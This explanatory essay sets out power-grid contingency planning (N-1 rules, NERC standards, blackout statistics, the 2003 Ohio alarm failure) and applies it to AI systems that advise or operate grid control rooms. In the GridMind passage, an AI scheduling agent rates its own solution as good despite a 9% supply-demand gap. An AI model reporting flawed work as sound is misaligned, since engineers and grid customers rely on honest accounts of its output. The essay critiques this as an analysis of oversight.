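# What power-grid contingency planning teaches about containing failures of AI operators

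## How a power grid is run, and what AI does in its control rooms

Contingency planning is how power-grid operators prepare for the unplanned loss of parts of the grid. A grid connects power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and customers into a single system, often across half a continent. Parts of it fail every day, as when lightning hits a line, a boiler leaks or a control computer freezes. Engineers call each loss a contingency, and over decades they have worked out ways to keep one loss from turning into a blackout. Utilities and cloud companies now face a similar problem with AI systems, which have begun to take over parts of their work. These systems also fail, and copies of one model may fail in many places at once.

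### Balance, frequency and flow

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so generation has to equal consumption plus losses at every instant. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs hold some energy, but they too must supply it at the moment customers use it. A large turbine and its generator weigh hundreds of tonnes and turn in step with the grid, which runs at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the energy of these spinning machines makes up the difference, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected network. Excess supply speeds them up and raises the frequency. Operators anywhere on the network can therefore tell from the frequency whether supply matches demand.

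A textbook formula gives the speed of the fall just after a loss:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{S}$$

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the lost power, *S* the combined rating of the generators still running, and *H* the number of seconds their kinetic energy could supply their full output. If a grid with 50,000 megawatts of running generators and an *H* of 4 seconds loses a 1,000-megawatt plant, its frequency starts to fall by 0.15 hertz per second. In most of North America, automatic devices begin to cut off customers at about 59.5 hertz, which this grid would reach in a little over three seconds without any response. Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and add no spinning mass, so *H* shrinks as their share grows.

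Lines pose a different problem because operators don't choose the route electricity takes. Power divides among all the available paths according to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current, and it divides again as soon as a path is lost. Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts between two cities, 300 each, and each is rated for 400. A tree touches one line, and that line's circuit breakers open. The plants still produce 900 megawatts and customers still use it, so within a fraction of a second the other two lines carry 450 each, about 112% of their rating. An overloaded line heats up and sags over minutes, which gives operators some time to respond. To avoid depending on that time, they leave enough spare capacity for the system to stay within its limits after the loss of any single part, a rule known as N-1.

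### Who acts, and how fast

The fastest response comes from protective relays, local devices that open a breaker when their own measurements pass a set limit. Relays and breakers typically clear a fault in about a tenth of a second or less. They operate without human approval because the equipment would be damaged before a person could react.

When the 1,000-megawatt plant goes offline, governors on the remaining turbines detect the drop in speed and let in more steam or water within seconds. This stops the grid's frequency from falling further but leaves it below normal. Automatic generation control, a program in the control room, then sends new output targets to selected power plants every few seconds and brings the frequency back toward normal over several minutes.

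Human operators work on a scale of minutes. They start reserve plants, shift production away from an overloaded line, telephone neighbouring operators and, as a last resort, order load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep power on for the rest. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes their two main tools. The supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) monitors and controls the equipment. The energy management system (EMS) works out the grid's present condition from incomplete measurements, using a program called the state estimator, and calculates what would happen if equipment were lost. A reliability coordinator watches a wide region and can direct the operators inside it. This regional view is needed because local operators see little of their neighbours' lines, and trouble can spread from one company's grid to another's.

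Automation has acted alone on power grids for generations. This is a poor argument for trusting large language models, mainly because nobody can write down a model's rule in a few lines and test it across its whole range of inputs, as an engineer can with a relay.

### Independent, correlated and cascading failure

Two failures are independent when neither makes the other more likely, such as a pump breaking at a plant in one state on the day lightning strikes a line in another. Failures are correlated when several parts fail together more often than chance would produce, usually from a common cause, such as a cold night that freezes instruments at many plants. In a cascading failure, each loss strains other parts and makes them fail in turn, as when the two surviving lines in the example above sag into trees one after the other.

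Correlated failures make it far more likely that many power plants will be out at once. If ten plants are each out of service 5% of the time and fail independently, all ten are out together about once in ten trillion hours. Now suppose severe cold covers 2% of the hours and gives each plant its own 50% chance of being out. If the plants perform slightly better in mild weather, each is still out 5% of the time overall, but all ten are out together about once in 50,000 hours, which is less than six years. A planner who checked each plant's record separately would miss this added risk.

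Real blackouts mix these mechanisms, and AI could introduce either of the dangerous ones. A single model used in twenty control rooms could be a common cause of failures in all of them. Its mistakes could also start a cascade if they push power from one area onto the lines of the next.

### From advice to action

An AI operator is an AI system that can itself change the state of infrastructure or of the software that runs it. How much authority it has matters more than what kind of model it contains. At the level of advice, the system recommends a command and a human types it, so the system is not an operator. With action after approval, the AI prepares the command and sends it once a person agrees. With action alone, it sends the command without approval, and people find out afterwards only if they check.

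These categories are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. A dispatcher who has ninety seconds to approve a forty-step switching plan cannot check much of it. An AI with no authority to act can still do harm by giving bad advice if the person who receives it has no other source of information about the grid.

In almost all the uses of AI in grid control rooms that utilities, vendors and laboratories have publicly described up to late 2026, the AI advises human operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024, when the practical question was still how such tools might help a human operator. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies followed with guidance in December 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence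 and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, describes decision-support systems that give its staff real-time insights and recommendations. OATI, a software vendor, claims that its product cut the daily processing of outage notes at the California grid operator from six hours to 30 minutes, with people in control of every critical decision.

The best-documented assistant is eGridGPT, from the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi and colleagues built it because an operator in an emergency needs to find the right paragraph quickly, and NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, in addition to regional and company manuals. In their design, a language model analyses the procedures and suggests actions, and a physics-based simulation of the grid (a "digital twin") tests them before the operator receives a recommendation. Choi and colleagues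 leave the final decision to a human because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

Their first trial was more modest than the design. Control rooms and planning departments keep separate models of the same grid, often with different names for the same transformer, so the team had a language model match the names. They then simulated a disturbance on the converted model and compared the results with the version from the energy management system. Power flow on a major path and frequency at a high-voltage substation agreed closely. Matching names is useful clerical work, but the trial provides little evidence of how the assistant would perform in a crisis.

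By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard that runs on a model on the utility's own premises. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, also listed obstacles to wider adoption. Confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting the data they would need for training. Utilities follow NERC's security rules and avoid the cloud. The grid obeys physical laws, while a model's output is probabilistic, and no training set contains the extreme events in which help would be most welcome. Choi also noted that human operators must pass a NERC certification exam and that it was unclear what the equivalent for an AI would be.

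### The GridMind experiment

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives the contingency analysis itself to AI agents. A user types a request in ordinary language. An agent works out which calculation the request calls for, runs a conventional power-flow solver (a program that computes how much power each line carries), and explains the result. Every figure is meant to come from the solver's stored output, never from the language model itself.

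Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory tested six language models on a standard test network with 118 nodes, 175 lines and 11 transformers. Each model had to name the five most critical lines and calculate the worst overload that losing them would cause. Five models named the same five lines and gave a maximum overload of 137%, which appears to mean 137% of a line's rating. GPT-5 Mini named four of those lines and a different fifth, and reported 165%. The runs took 25 to 93 seconds, which is fast enough to advise a person but far too slow to replace a relay.

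Jin and colleagues take the agreement as a sign of consistent accuracy, and suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the other models missed. They had no reference answer for this task, so they could not check. GPT-5 Mini listed line 9 where the others listed line 6. For the four lines that appear on both lists, the other models found nothing worse than 137%. If all the runs used the same network in the same condition, there are two possible explanations for GPT-5 Mini's 165%. Either it comes from the loss of line 9, in which case five of the six models left out the most dangerous line on any of the lists, or it is an error. An ordinary program that removed each of the 186 lines and transformers in turn would show which explanation is right.

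The five matching answers are also weaker evidence than they look, since all the agents called the same solver on the same data. Using a reliable solver guards against invented numbers, but an agent can still ask it about the wrong lines.

A sample session from GridMind's other agent, which schedules generators at the lowest cost, also contains a problem. It shows customers using 4,242 megawatts and power plants producing 3,868, a gap of about 9% that no real grid could sustain. The cause may be a bookkeeping error, since the session counts 53 generators and the paper's description of the same network has 54. The agent flagged the discrepancy and proposed checks, but it also rated the quality of its solution as good. An engineer who reads this output can stop and find the missing generator. If the agent acted without review, the same output might already have gone out as a dispatch order.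 Argonne National Laboratory presents GridMind as a source of recommendations that does not replace operators, and on this evidence that is the right role for it.

### What is coming, and who can check it

Much of the public money for the next stage comes through the Genesis Mission, a US programme that applies AI to science and engineering. One of its 26 initial challenges is for the grid, where the Department of Energy hopes to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster. In *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Larson (2026) describes tools to manage grid operations, speed up the studies that precede new connections and support operators in real time.

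Most of the projects with published details are for planning. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million effort to build GridFM, a foundation model (one large model that users can adapt to many tasks) for the electric grid. It is meant to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second, mainly to work out where the grid can take new loads. POWER Magazine reports that another project uses AI agents to help developers correct their applications to connect to the grid. Grid operators estimate that 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient. Mistakes in this kind of work surface months later, and many people review the work before then. But NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists support for control and operations among the possible uses of grid foundation models, so the programme is not limited to planning.

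Some companies are starting to go beyond using AI for advice. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, plans to have AI agents "execute multi-step processes autonomously", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. It declined to name the processes, but the plans described alongside them concern financial planning and demand forecasts, and people remain accountable. On the customers' side of the meter, Emerald AI sells software that slows or moves a data centre's computing work when a utility asks it to reduce load. In a British test, the software cut a data centre's load by more than a third in under a minute. The utility and the data centre agree the limits in advance. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility preparing its own trial, still insists on full control of the breaker in exchange for a faster connection, because it wants a way to cut the load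 that does not depend on the software.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that uneven output and output that nobody can audit limit wider deployment of AI at utilities. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. This is a serious defect in an industry that investigates every large blackout from its logs. If investigators cannot establish why an AI operator opened a breaker, they cannot say whether the same model would do it again elsewhere.

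Regulators do not even know what AI is in use. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies and procedures. Its concerns included hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and it said that the extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear", as Utility Dive reported. Utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, with the first filings due in 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

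The known uses in New York are low-risk: outage prediction, inspections, customer service, and drone pictures of trees near power lines. The commission's definition of an AI system is much broader, covering any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments. This includes both a demand forecast and a program that switches equipment by itself. An inventory would be far more useful for contingency planning if it also recorded which systems can act without approval and which of them share a model.

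## Contingency analysis: planning for the loss of any one part

Contingency analysis begins with an inventory of every line, transformer and generator whose loss could endanger the grid. A program calculates how the grid would run without each item in turn, and operators correct any problem while the item is still working. They aim to meet the N-1 rule at all times. After a loss, the limits are generally emergency ratings, the higher loads that equipment can carry for a limited time, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The grid must also stay stable. A grid that can withstand the worst single loss can also withstand milder ones.

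### How control rooms run the analysis

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine in North American control rooms, which starts with the state estimator. Even a small operator collects thousands of measurements every few seconds, some of which are wrong or missing. The estimator fits a model of the network to these measurements and calculates the voltage at every node, then uses the voltages to calculate the power flows. If the model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, every later step will analyze the wrong network.

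The next step is to compile the contingency list, which in practice includes the separate loss of each piece of equipment above 99 kilovolts and each generator of at least 50 megawatts. Engineers add pairs that could plausibly fail together, such as two lines on the same tower. For a very large territory, such as the western North American grid, the list can exceed 9,000 entries.

The program then removes one entry at a time and solves the power-flow equations for the grid that remains. Most utilities repeat the assessment every five minutes, so 9,000 entries require about 30 solutions a second. A contingency counts as "harmful" if it would load equipment above 100% of its rating or push a voltage outside its limits, and as "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to at least 95% of its rating. When the program finds no solution, the operator usually calls an engineer immediately,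 because the cause may be an error in the model or a real risk of voltage collapse across the area.

When the program finds a harmful contingency, the operator acts before anything fails. The operator starts with measures that cost nothing: switching in capacitors to support the voltage, changing generators' voltage settings, or taking lines in or out of service. If these are not enough, the operator shifts production between power plants, which costs money because the cheapest plants then run less. The operator sheds load only as a last resort. Because relieving one line can overload another, the operator tests each plan against the present grid and then against the other contingencies. The plan then goes to the reliability coordinator for approval. An AI operator's plans could go through the same checks before they take effect.

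Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues found that few, if any, had reached utility control rooms by 2024. A grid's layout changes whenever someone opens a switch, which makes valid training data hard to assemble.

### Where the power goes when a line fails

Thousands of full solutions take a lot of computing, so engineers also use a faster approximation. It ignores reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltage but delivers no energy. The new flow on any line *l* after the loss of line *k* is then

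$$f_l' = f_l + d_{l,k}\,f_k$$

*f*ₗ and *f*ₖ are the flows on the two lines just before the loss, and *f*ₗ′ is the flow on line *l* afterwards. The line-outage distribution factor *d* is the share of line *k*'s old flow that moves to line *l*. It depends on the network's layout and line impedances but not on how much power the lines carry, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it until the layout changes. The factor is negative when the redirected power runs against the existing flow on line *l* and so reduces it.

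To derive the factor, suppose that line *k* is still in service and someone sends one extra megawatt from one of its ends to the other. Let *h*ₗₖ be the part that travels over line *l*, and *h*ₖₖ the part that travels over line *k* itself. Now increase this imaginary transfer to *x* megawatts, just enough for line *k* to carry exactly *x*. All the power on line *k* then comes from the imaginary source and returns to it, so opening the line would change nothing elsewhere. This condition, *f*ₖ + *h*ₖₖ*x* = *x*, gives the size of *x*, and a share *h*ₗₖ of it flows over line *l*:

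$$d_{l,k} = \frac{h_{l,k}}{1-h_{k,k}}$$

If line *k* is the only link between two parts of the grid, *h*ₖₖ equals 1 and the fraction is undefined. Losing the line would split the grid into islands, which require a different calculation.

For example, three identical parallel lines might each be rated at 100 megawatts and carry 60. An extra megawatt sent between their ends would split into thirds, so the factor is ⅓ divided by ⅔, or ½. If one line fails, each survivor picks up half of its flow and carries 60 + ½ × 60 = 90 megawatts, which is within its rating. If a second line fails before anyone reacts, the factor between the last two is 1, so the remaining line must carry 90 + 90 = 180 megawatts and will soon fail too.

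If three lines rated at 100 megawatts each carry 70, losing one shifts 35 megawatts onto each of the other two and overloads them at 105. Under N-1, the rule that the grid must withstand the loss of any one part, the three lines can therefore carry at most 200 megawatts together, although their ratings add up to 300. The spare third isn't needed on most days, so people who want cheaper power keep asking to use it.

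Experienced operators can estimate in their heads how heavily a line will be loaded if another fails. In a training case from Anderson and colleagues, one of three lines is out of service and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An operator would add 70 and 70 and expect 140% on the last line if one of them failed. The contingency analysis program calculated 134.8%, since roughly 7% of the lost line's power would flow by other routes. A rough estimate also helps catch software errors, because an operator who expects about 140% will notice if the program reports 14%.

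The calculation assumes that the grid moves smoothly to its new condition, but the loss of a large generator or a key line can set off oscillations that split the system. It also keeps equipment in service even if the first loss would disconnect it, so it can detect the start of a cascade but usually can't track how it spreads. Other programs simulate the transition, but they are far less common in control rooms because they need detailed models and often a great deal of computing power.

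### Planning for a second loss

After the first loss in the example, the two remaining lines carry 180 megawatts, but N-1 now allows only 100. Operators have to remove the other 80, for instance by raising output at plants near the customers and lowering it at the far end. N-1-1 describes one loss, a readjustment like this, and then a second loss. N-2 means that two parts fail with no time to readjust between them, and N-k extends this to any number *k* of parts. To be safe against N-2, the three lines could never carry more than 100 megawatts together, half of what N-1 permits.

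NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001) specifies what planners must simulate when they study the future grid. Version 5.1, which took effect in July 2023, starts from the intact grid (category P0) and adds seven categories of failure. The last column of the table excludes customers whose only supply runs through a failed part, because they lose power in any case.

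| Category | What planners simulate | May the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with limited exceptions up to 75 MW in the US |
| P2 | A line section that opens without a fault, or a fault in a busbar or breaker | Mostly only at 300 kV and below |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, readjustment, then one more loss | No, with the same exceptions as P1 |
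| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that fails to open | Mostly only at 300 kV and below |
| P5 | A fault, and the failure of a protection component that has no backup | Only at 300 kV and below |
| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer, voltage-support device or direct-current pole, readjustment, then another such loss | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two neighbouring lines on shared towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

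The simulated grid must stay stable in every category, without cascading or uncontrolled islands. If it does not, planners must write a corrective action plan, which may involve new equipment, automatic disconnection schemes or different operating procedures. NERC allowed utilities extra time to develop these plans for category P5, according to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024).

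The two N-1-1 categories, P3 and P6, protect customers differently. If a generator fails and then a line (P3), planners must keep nearly everyone supplied, but if two lines fail one after the other (P6), they may cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

TPL-001 requires much less for what it calls extreme events. These include any two losses without time to readjust between them, the loss of a whole substation, and the loss of every line on one right-of-way. The wide-area events are mostly common causes: a broken gas pipeline, wildfire, a hurricane, a successful cyber attack, or the shutdown of nuclear plants because of "problems with similarly designed plants". Planners must simulate the events they expect to be most severe. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate possible countermeasures but need not carry any out. A flaw in one AI model that many utilities use would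 resemble the nuclear case, and a planner could meet this requirement by studying the flaw without acting on the results.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's standards in the US, has already found this too weak for weather. In June 2023 it ordered a standard for extreme heat and cold, to close what Kang (2025), in *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, described as a gap in TPL-001-5.1. The resulting standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, requires planners to choose contingencies to test against extreme temperatures and define how they will recognise instability and cascading. Planners begin the study with extreme temperatures already in place, then simulate further losses. This tests a common cause more realistically than including weather as one entry in a list of extreme events.

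### Two different 30-minute rules

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes. Reliability coordinators have the same duty under NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Operational Analyses and Real-time Assessments*. The assessment uses current data to evaluate both present conditions and those that would follow a contingency. This requirement covers only completing the assessment, as NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) explains. The duty to act on the findings is separate.

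In 2003, industry rules required operators to restore the grid within 30 minutes of a contingency to a condition in which it could withstand the next-worst loss. Today's 30-minute limit instead sets the maximum time between assessments.

Under TOP-001-6, an operator must start its plan to correct the problem if monitoring or an assessment shows that a limit has been exceeded. Unlike older rules, the standard sets a fixed deadline only for the most dangerous limits, those whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages across a wide area. Each of these limits has its own maximum time for a violation, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues put it at 15 minutes in most cases.

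Assessing the grid only every 30 minutes could leave a new risk unassessed for almost half an hour. Suppose an operator completes an assessment at noon, loses a line at 12:01 and completes the next assessment at 12:30. The grid may have been one failure away from a cascade for 29 minutes, even though the operator met the assessment requirement. Operators commonly run the analysis every five minutes, which removes most of this delay. It also gives staff time to repair a failed program before the half hour is over.

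Operators must carry out the real-time assessment even when a program crashes. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes the assessment as a human evaluation of results from the state estimator and the contingency program, along with other information, so it must continue without those programs. Operators can ask the reliability coordinator to run the analysis for them, work from a saved model that they update by hand, or telephone for readings. If all telemetry is lost, NERC suggests sending people to chosen substations to report instrument readings. TOP-001-6 also requires redundant data links on separate routes within the main control centre, with a test at least every 90 days. These provisions address a weakness seen in Ohio in 2003, when operators failed to run their contingency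 analysis when they needed it. A utility that gave the assessment to an AI operator would still need people able to do it by hand.

### Too many combinations to test

A grid with 10,000 parts has 10,000 possible single losses. The number of pairs and triples is far greater:

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000 \qquad \binom{10{,}000}{3} \approx 167\ \text{billion}$$

At 30 solutions a second, the pairs would take 19 days and the triples about 176 years, but the results would be out of date within minutes. Even if Brookhaven Lab's GridFM reaches its target of a billion scenarios a day, it would need 72 minutes for all the pairs and more than five months for all the triples. Each further simultaneous loss multiplies the number of cases by thousands.

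Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to study. They can rank single losses with quick approximations, then search for dangerous pairs among the worst of them. This search finds pairs that are dangerous because of where the power would flow, but it doesn't identify parts that are likely to fail together for another reason, such as running the same faulty software. Identifying those requires knowledge of the equipment that the power-flow model doesn't include.

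### Likelihood and independence

Critics of N-1 point out that it does not account for how likely each loss is. The rule treats a line that lightning hits several times a year the same as a transformer that might fail once in fifty years. Spare capacity for the transformer may cost more than the blackouts it prevents. The rule also does not cover the loss of two exposed lines in a thunderstorm, which may be far more likely than the transformer failure.

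Defenders of N-1 can reply that a fixed rule needs no failure statistics, and that the statistics for rare failures are poor. An operator can apply the rule within minutes, and an auditor can check it afterwards. If the rule depended on probabilities, people would dispute them whenever spare capacity became expensive. The industry also makes some rough allowance for likelihood: the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that a few areas operate to N-2, for example around dense cities or where lines share a structure. This reply is convincing for a control room under heavy load, but weaker for planners, who have months to weigh the odds. A rule that needs no statistics is attractive for AI operators because they have almost no failure record on power grids.

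The objection about independence is more serious, because N-1 depends on having time to readjust between failures, and a common cause can remove that time. If eleven lines share a region's load and each fails independently once a year on average, a second line will fail within half an hour of a first about once in 160 years. Half an hour to readjust is then ample protection. But if the first failure usually comes in a storm that makes every other line a hundred times more likely to fail, a second failure will follow within half an hour more than once every two years.

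The industry knows that failures can be related. The task force warned that several contingencies in one area are "likely to be interdependent rather than random" and that planning studies should have anticipated them. Categories P4, P5 and P7 each describe a known way for one event to disable several parts. N-1 also protects against one kind of dependence, the cascade. If the first loss doesn't overload any remaining part, overloads can't spread the failure further.

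This works well for dependencies that engineers have identified, especially those visible on a drawing, such as a shared tower. Engineers discover other dependencies only after a blackout. A contingency list built from a network diagram would treat two distant control rooms as independent even if they used the same AI model.

### How large blackouts become

The record of past blackouts suggests that large ones are not just rare coincidences. If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become very rare, with an average of 100 megawatts, only about one blackout in 485 million would exceed 2,000 megawatts. But the August 2003 blackout cut off an estimated 61,800 megawatts.

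Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, examined 15 years of North American records and found a much slower decline. Large blackouts followed a power law, in which the probability density of a blackout of size *s* is

$$p(s) \propto s^{-\beta}$$

Later work has found similar tails elsewhere. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists exponents for the energy that customers did not receive: 1.3 to 2.0 in North America, 1.6 in New Zealand, 1.8 in China and 1.7 across Europe. For lost power, the exponents include 1.7 in Norway, 2.0 in North America and 2.1 in Europe.

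Larger blackouts cause more total loss than smaller ones only when the exponent *β* is below 2. If we group blackouts into classes, each covering sizes ten times larger than the class before, the number of blackouts changes by a factor of 10^(1−*β*) from one class to the next. Each blackout is about ten times as large, so the total loss changes by a factor of 10^(2−*β*). With an exponent of 1.7, the larger class has a fifth as many blackouts but causes twice the total loss. With an exponent of 2.1, it causes about a fifth less total loss than the smaller class.

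Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk*, concluded from data for the western grid that large blackouts carry more risk than medium-sized ones. They also found that the average blackout size varies greatly from year to year, so a few quiet years are poor evidence that a grid has become safer. However, estimates of how often the largest blackouts occur are uncertain. According to *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), modern methods that concentrate on the largest events clearly indicate a finite average size, which implies a power-law exponent above 2. Large blackouts would then contribute somewhat less to risk than smaller ones, measured in megawatts. They may still dominate in cost, since a long, widespread outage also disables the services people need to cope with it.

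Carreras and colleagues explain the power law by self-organised criticality, which is usually illustrated with a sandpile. Falling grains make the pile steeper and slides make it flatter, so it stays near the slope at which one more grain can start a slide of any size. Similarly, growing demand pushes a grid's lines towards their limits, and engineers reinforce them after blackouts. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues found that the North American data were consistent with a grid designed and operated near such a critical point.

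Preventing small blackouts may increase the risk of large ones. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a continually upgraded transmission system. In some runs, safety measures made blackouts of every size rarer but left the ratio of large to small ones unchanged. In others, measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent. This is probably because small blackouts prompt reinforcement. Without them, more lines end up operating close to their limits, so any failure that still occurs spreads further.

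Other researchers dispute the mechanism. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an analysis of 19 years of North American data, questions whether the sandpile is a suitable model for blackouts. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* traces the power law to city sizes, which follow a similar distribution, and explains the largest blackouts as the disconnection of very large cities. On that account, fewer small blackouts would not by themselves make large ones more likely. Some simulations don't produce a power law, only very small and very large blackouts. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, reconciled the two kinds of result by varying how much overload the lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail.

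The heavy tail is therefore much better established than any explanation of it. The claim about small blackouts rests on simulations of one disputed mechanism, but it still gives utilities a reason to track spare capacity as well as the number of incidents. Suppose an AI operator prevented nearly all small outages and the utility responded by loading its lines more heavily. The number of incidents would fall, but there would be less spare capacity to stop the next large failure.

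## Ohio, 14 August 2003: a control room without working alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy, whose control-room alarms had stopped working almost two hours earlier. For most of that time, the operators did not know the alarms had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon's events from computer records, relay data and recorded telephone calls.

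### The grid at 15:05

The day was warm, and demand was high but not exceptional. FirstEnergy was importing about a fifth of its power, and two generating units that normally supported the voltage around Cleveland were already out of service. A third, Eastlake 5, shut down at 13:31. In the 15 minutes before that, one operator had been calling power plants to ask for voltage support.

But the grid still met the N-1 rule at 15:05. The task force's investigators built a model with more than 43,000 nodes and matched it to readings from over 1,500 places. They used it to test the grid as it stood then against more than 800 possible losses. None would have overloaded a line or pushed a voltage outside its limits.

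Less than a minute later a 345-kilovolt line called Harding-Chamberlin failed. Two of the 800 tested losses would now have pushed other lines past their emergency ratings, and N-1 allows none. Those two were the loss of the Perry nuclear plant and the loss of a second 345-kilovolt line, Hanna-Juniper. When the investigators put Eastlake 5 back into the model, these overloads disappeared, so the danger came from losing the generator and Harding-Chamberlin together.

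The N-1 result at 15:05 also doesn't show how small the margin was. If Perry had shut down before the line failed, an extra 150 megawatts of demand, about 2% of the load around Cleveland and Akron, could have caused a voltage collapse. FirstEnergy had known since at least 1998 that losing Perry was the most critical single outage in the Cleveland area, but the investigators found no plan for it.

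Under the rules of the time, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after losing a line to make the grid safe against the next loss. The Hanna-Juniper line failed after 26 minutes. The operators had not used that time to secure the grid because they did not know the first line had failed. They had a contingency analysis program, but it had had problems since 1995, so staff ran it manually when they had doubts about the grid, and nobody consulted it that afternoon.

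### How the alarms failed

No operator can watch thousands of readings at once, so an alarm program compares them with their limits and alerts the operator, by sound and on screen, when something changes. FirstEnergy's alarm program ran inside XA/21, an energy management system made by GE.

The fault was a race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on which process reaches shared data first. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a coding mistake let two processes write to one data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14.

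Unprocessed events then piled up behind the stalled alarm program. Some remote terminals in substations stopped working within about ten minutes, and at 14:41 the main server failed. This triggered a failover, the automatic transfer of a failed computer's work to its backup. Failover is a good defence against a broken computer, but here it transferred everything intact, including the stalled alarm program, and FirstEnergy's backup server failed 13 minutes later.

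With both servers down, operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. Automatic generation control stopped, and several strip charts showed flat lines. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed the charts.

Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and investigators found no evidence that the staff had told the operators about the server failures.

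The two groups first discussed the alarms at 15:42, when an operator reported that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. They considered a cold reboot, which means shutting down and restarting every computer in the system. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the reboot. Staff did the cold reboot early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

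GE's engineers needed about eight weeks to find the bug. The alarm routine had roughly a million lines of code, and the error could occur only within a few milliseconds. They had to slow the program down by adding delays to reproduce it. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed developers for ignoring decades of research on building robust software.

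Three million clean hours is weaker evidence than it sounds. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{3{,}000{,}000} = 1\ \text{per million hours}$$

More than 100 utilities used XA/21, and 100 systems together run for about 876,000 hours a year. GE's record was therefore compatible with nearly one such failure a year across those systems. Assuming a constant failure rate is also generous, because an unusual combination of alarm conditions on the grid triggered the bug. A program with this kind of flaw may be most likely to fail when operators most need it. The same calculation applies to an AI vendor that cites a long record without incidents.

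### The regional coordinator's state estimator

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator and should have been able to warn it. But MISO's state estimator was ineffective from 12:15 to 16:04, for reasons unrelated to FirstEnergy's software.

The trouble began when a line in Indiana went out of service but the estimator's model still showed it as working, so the calculated flows no longer matched the measured ones. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model and got a good solution at about 13:00. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on, and nobody noticed for more than an hour.

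When staff restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, the estimator failed again, this time because MISO's model still showed the Stuart-Atlanta line in service. The line, in southern Ohio, had gone out of service at 14:02 after touching a tree. It was in the area of another coordinator, PJM, and its loss had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's grid.

At 15:08 an engineer worked out from experience that the Stuart-Atlanta line was the problem, removed it from the model and got a valid solution. He told the operators, who checked their outage schedule and wrongly assured him that the line was in service. He put the line back in the model, and the estimator failed again. Twenty minutes passed before anyone called PJM to ask whether the line was in service.

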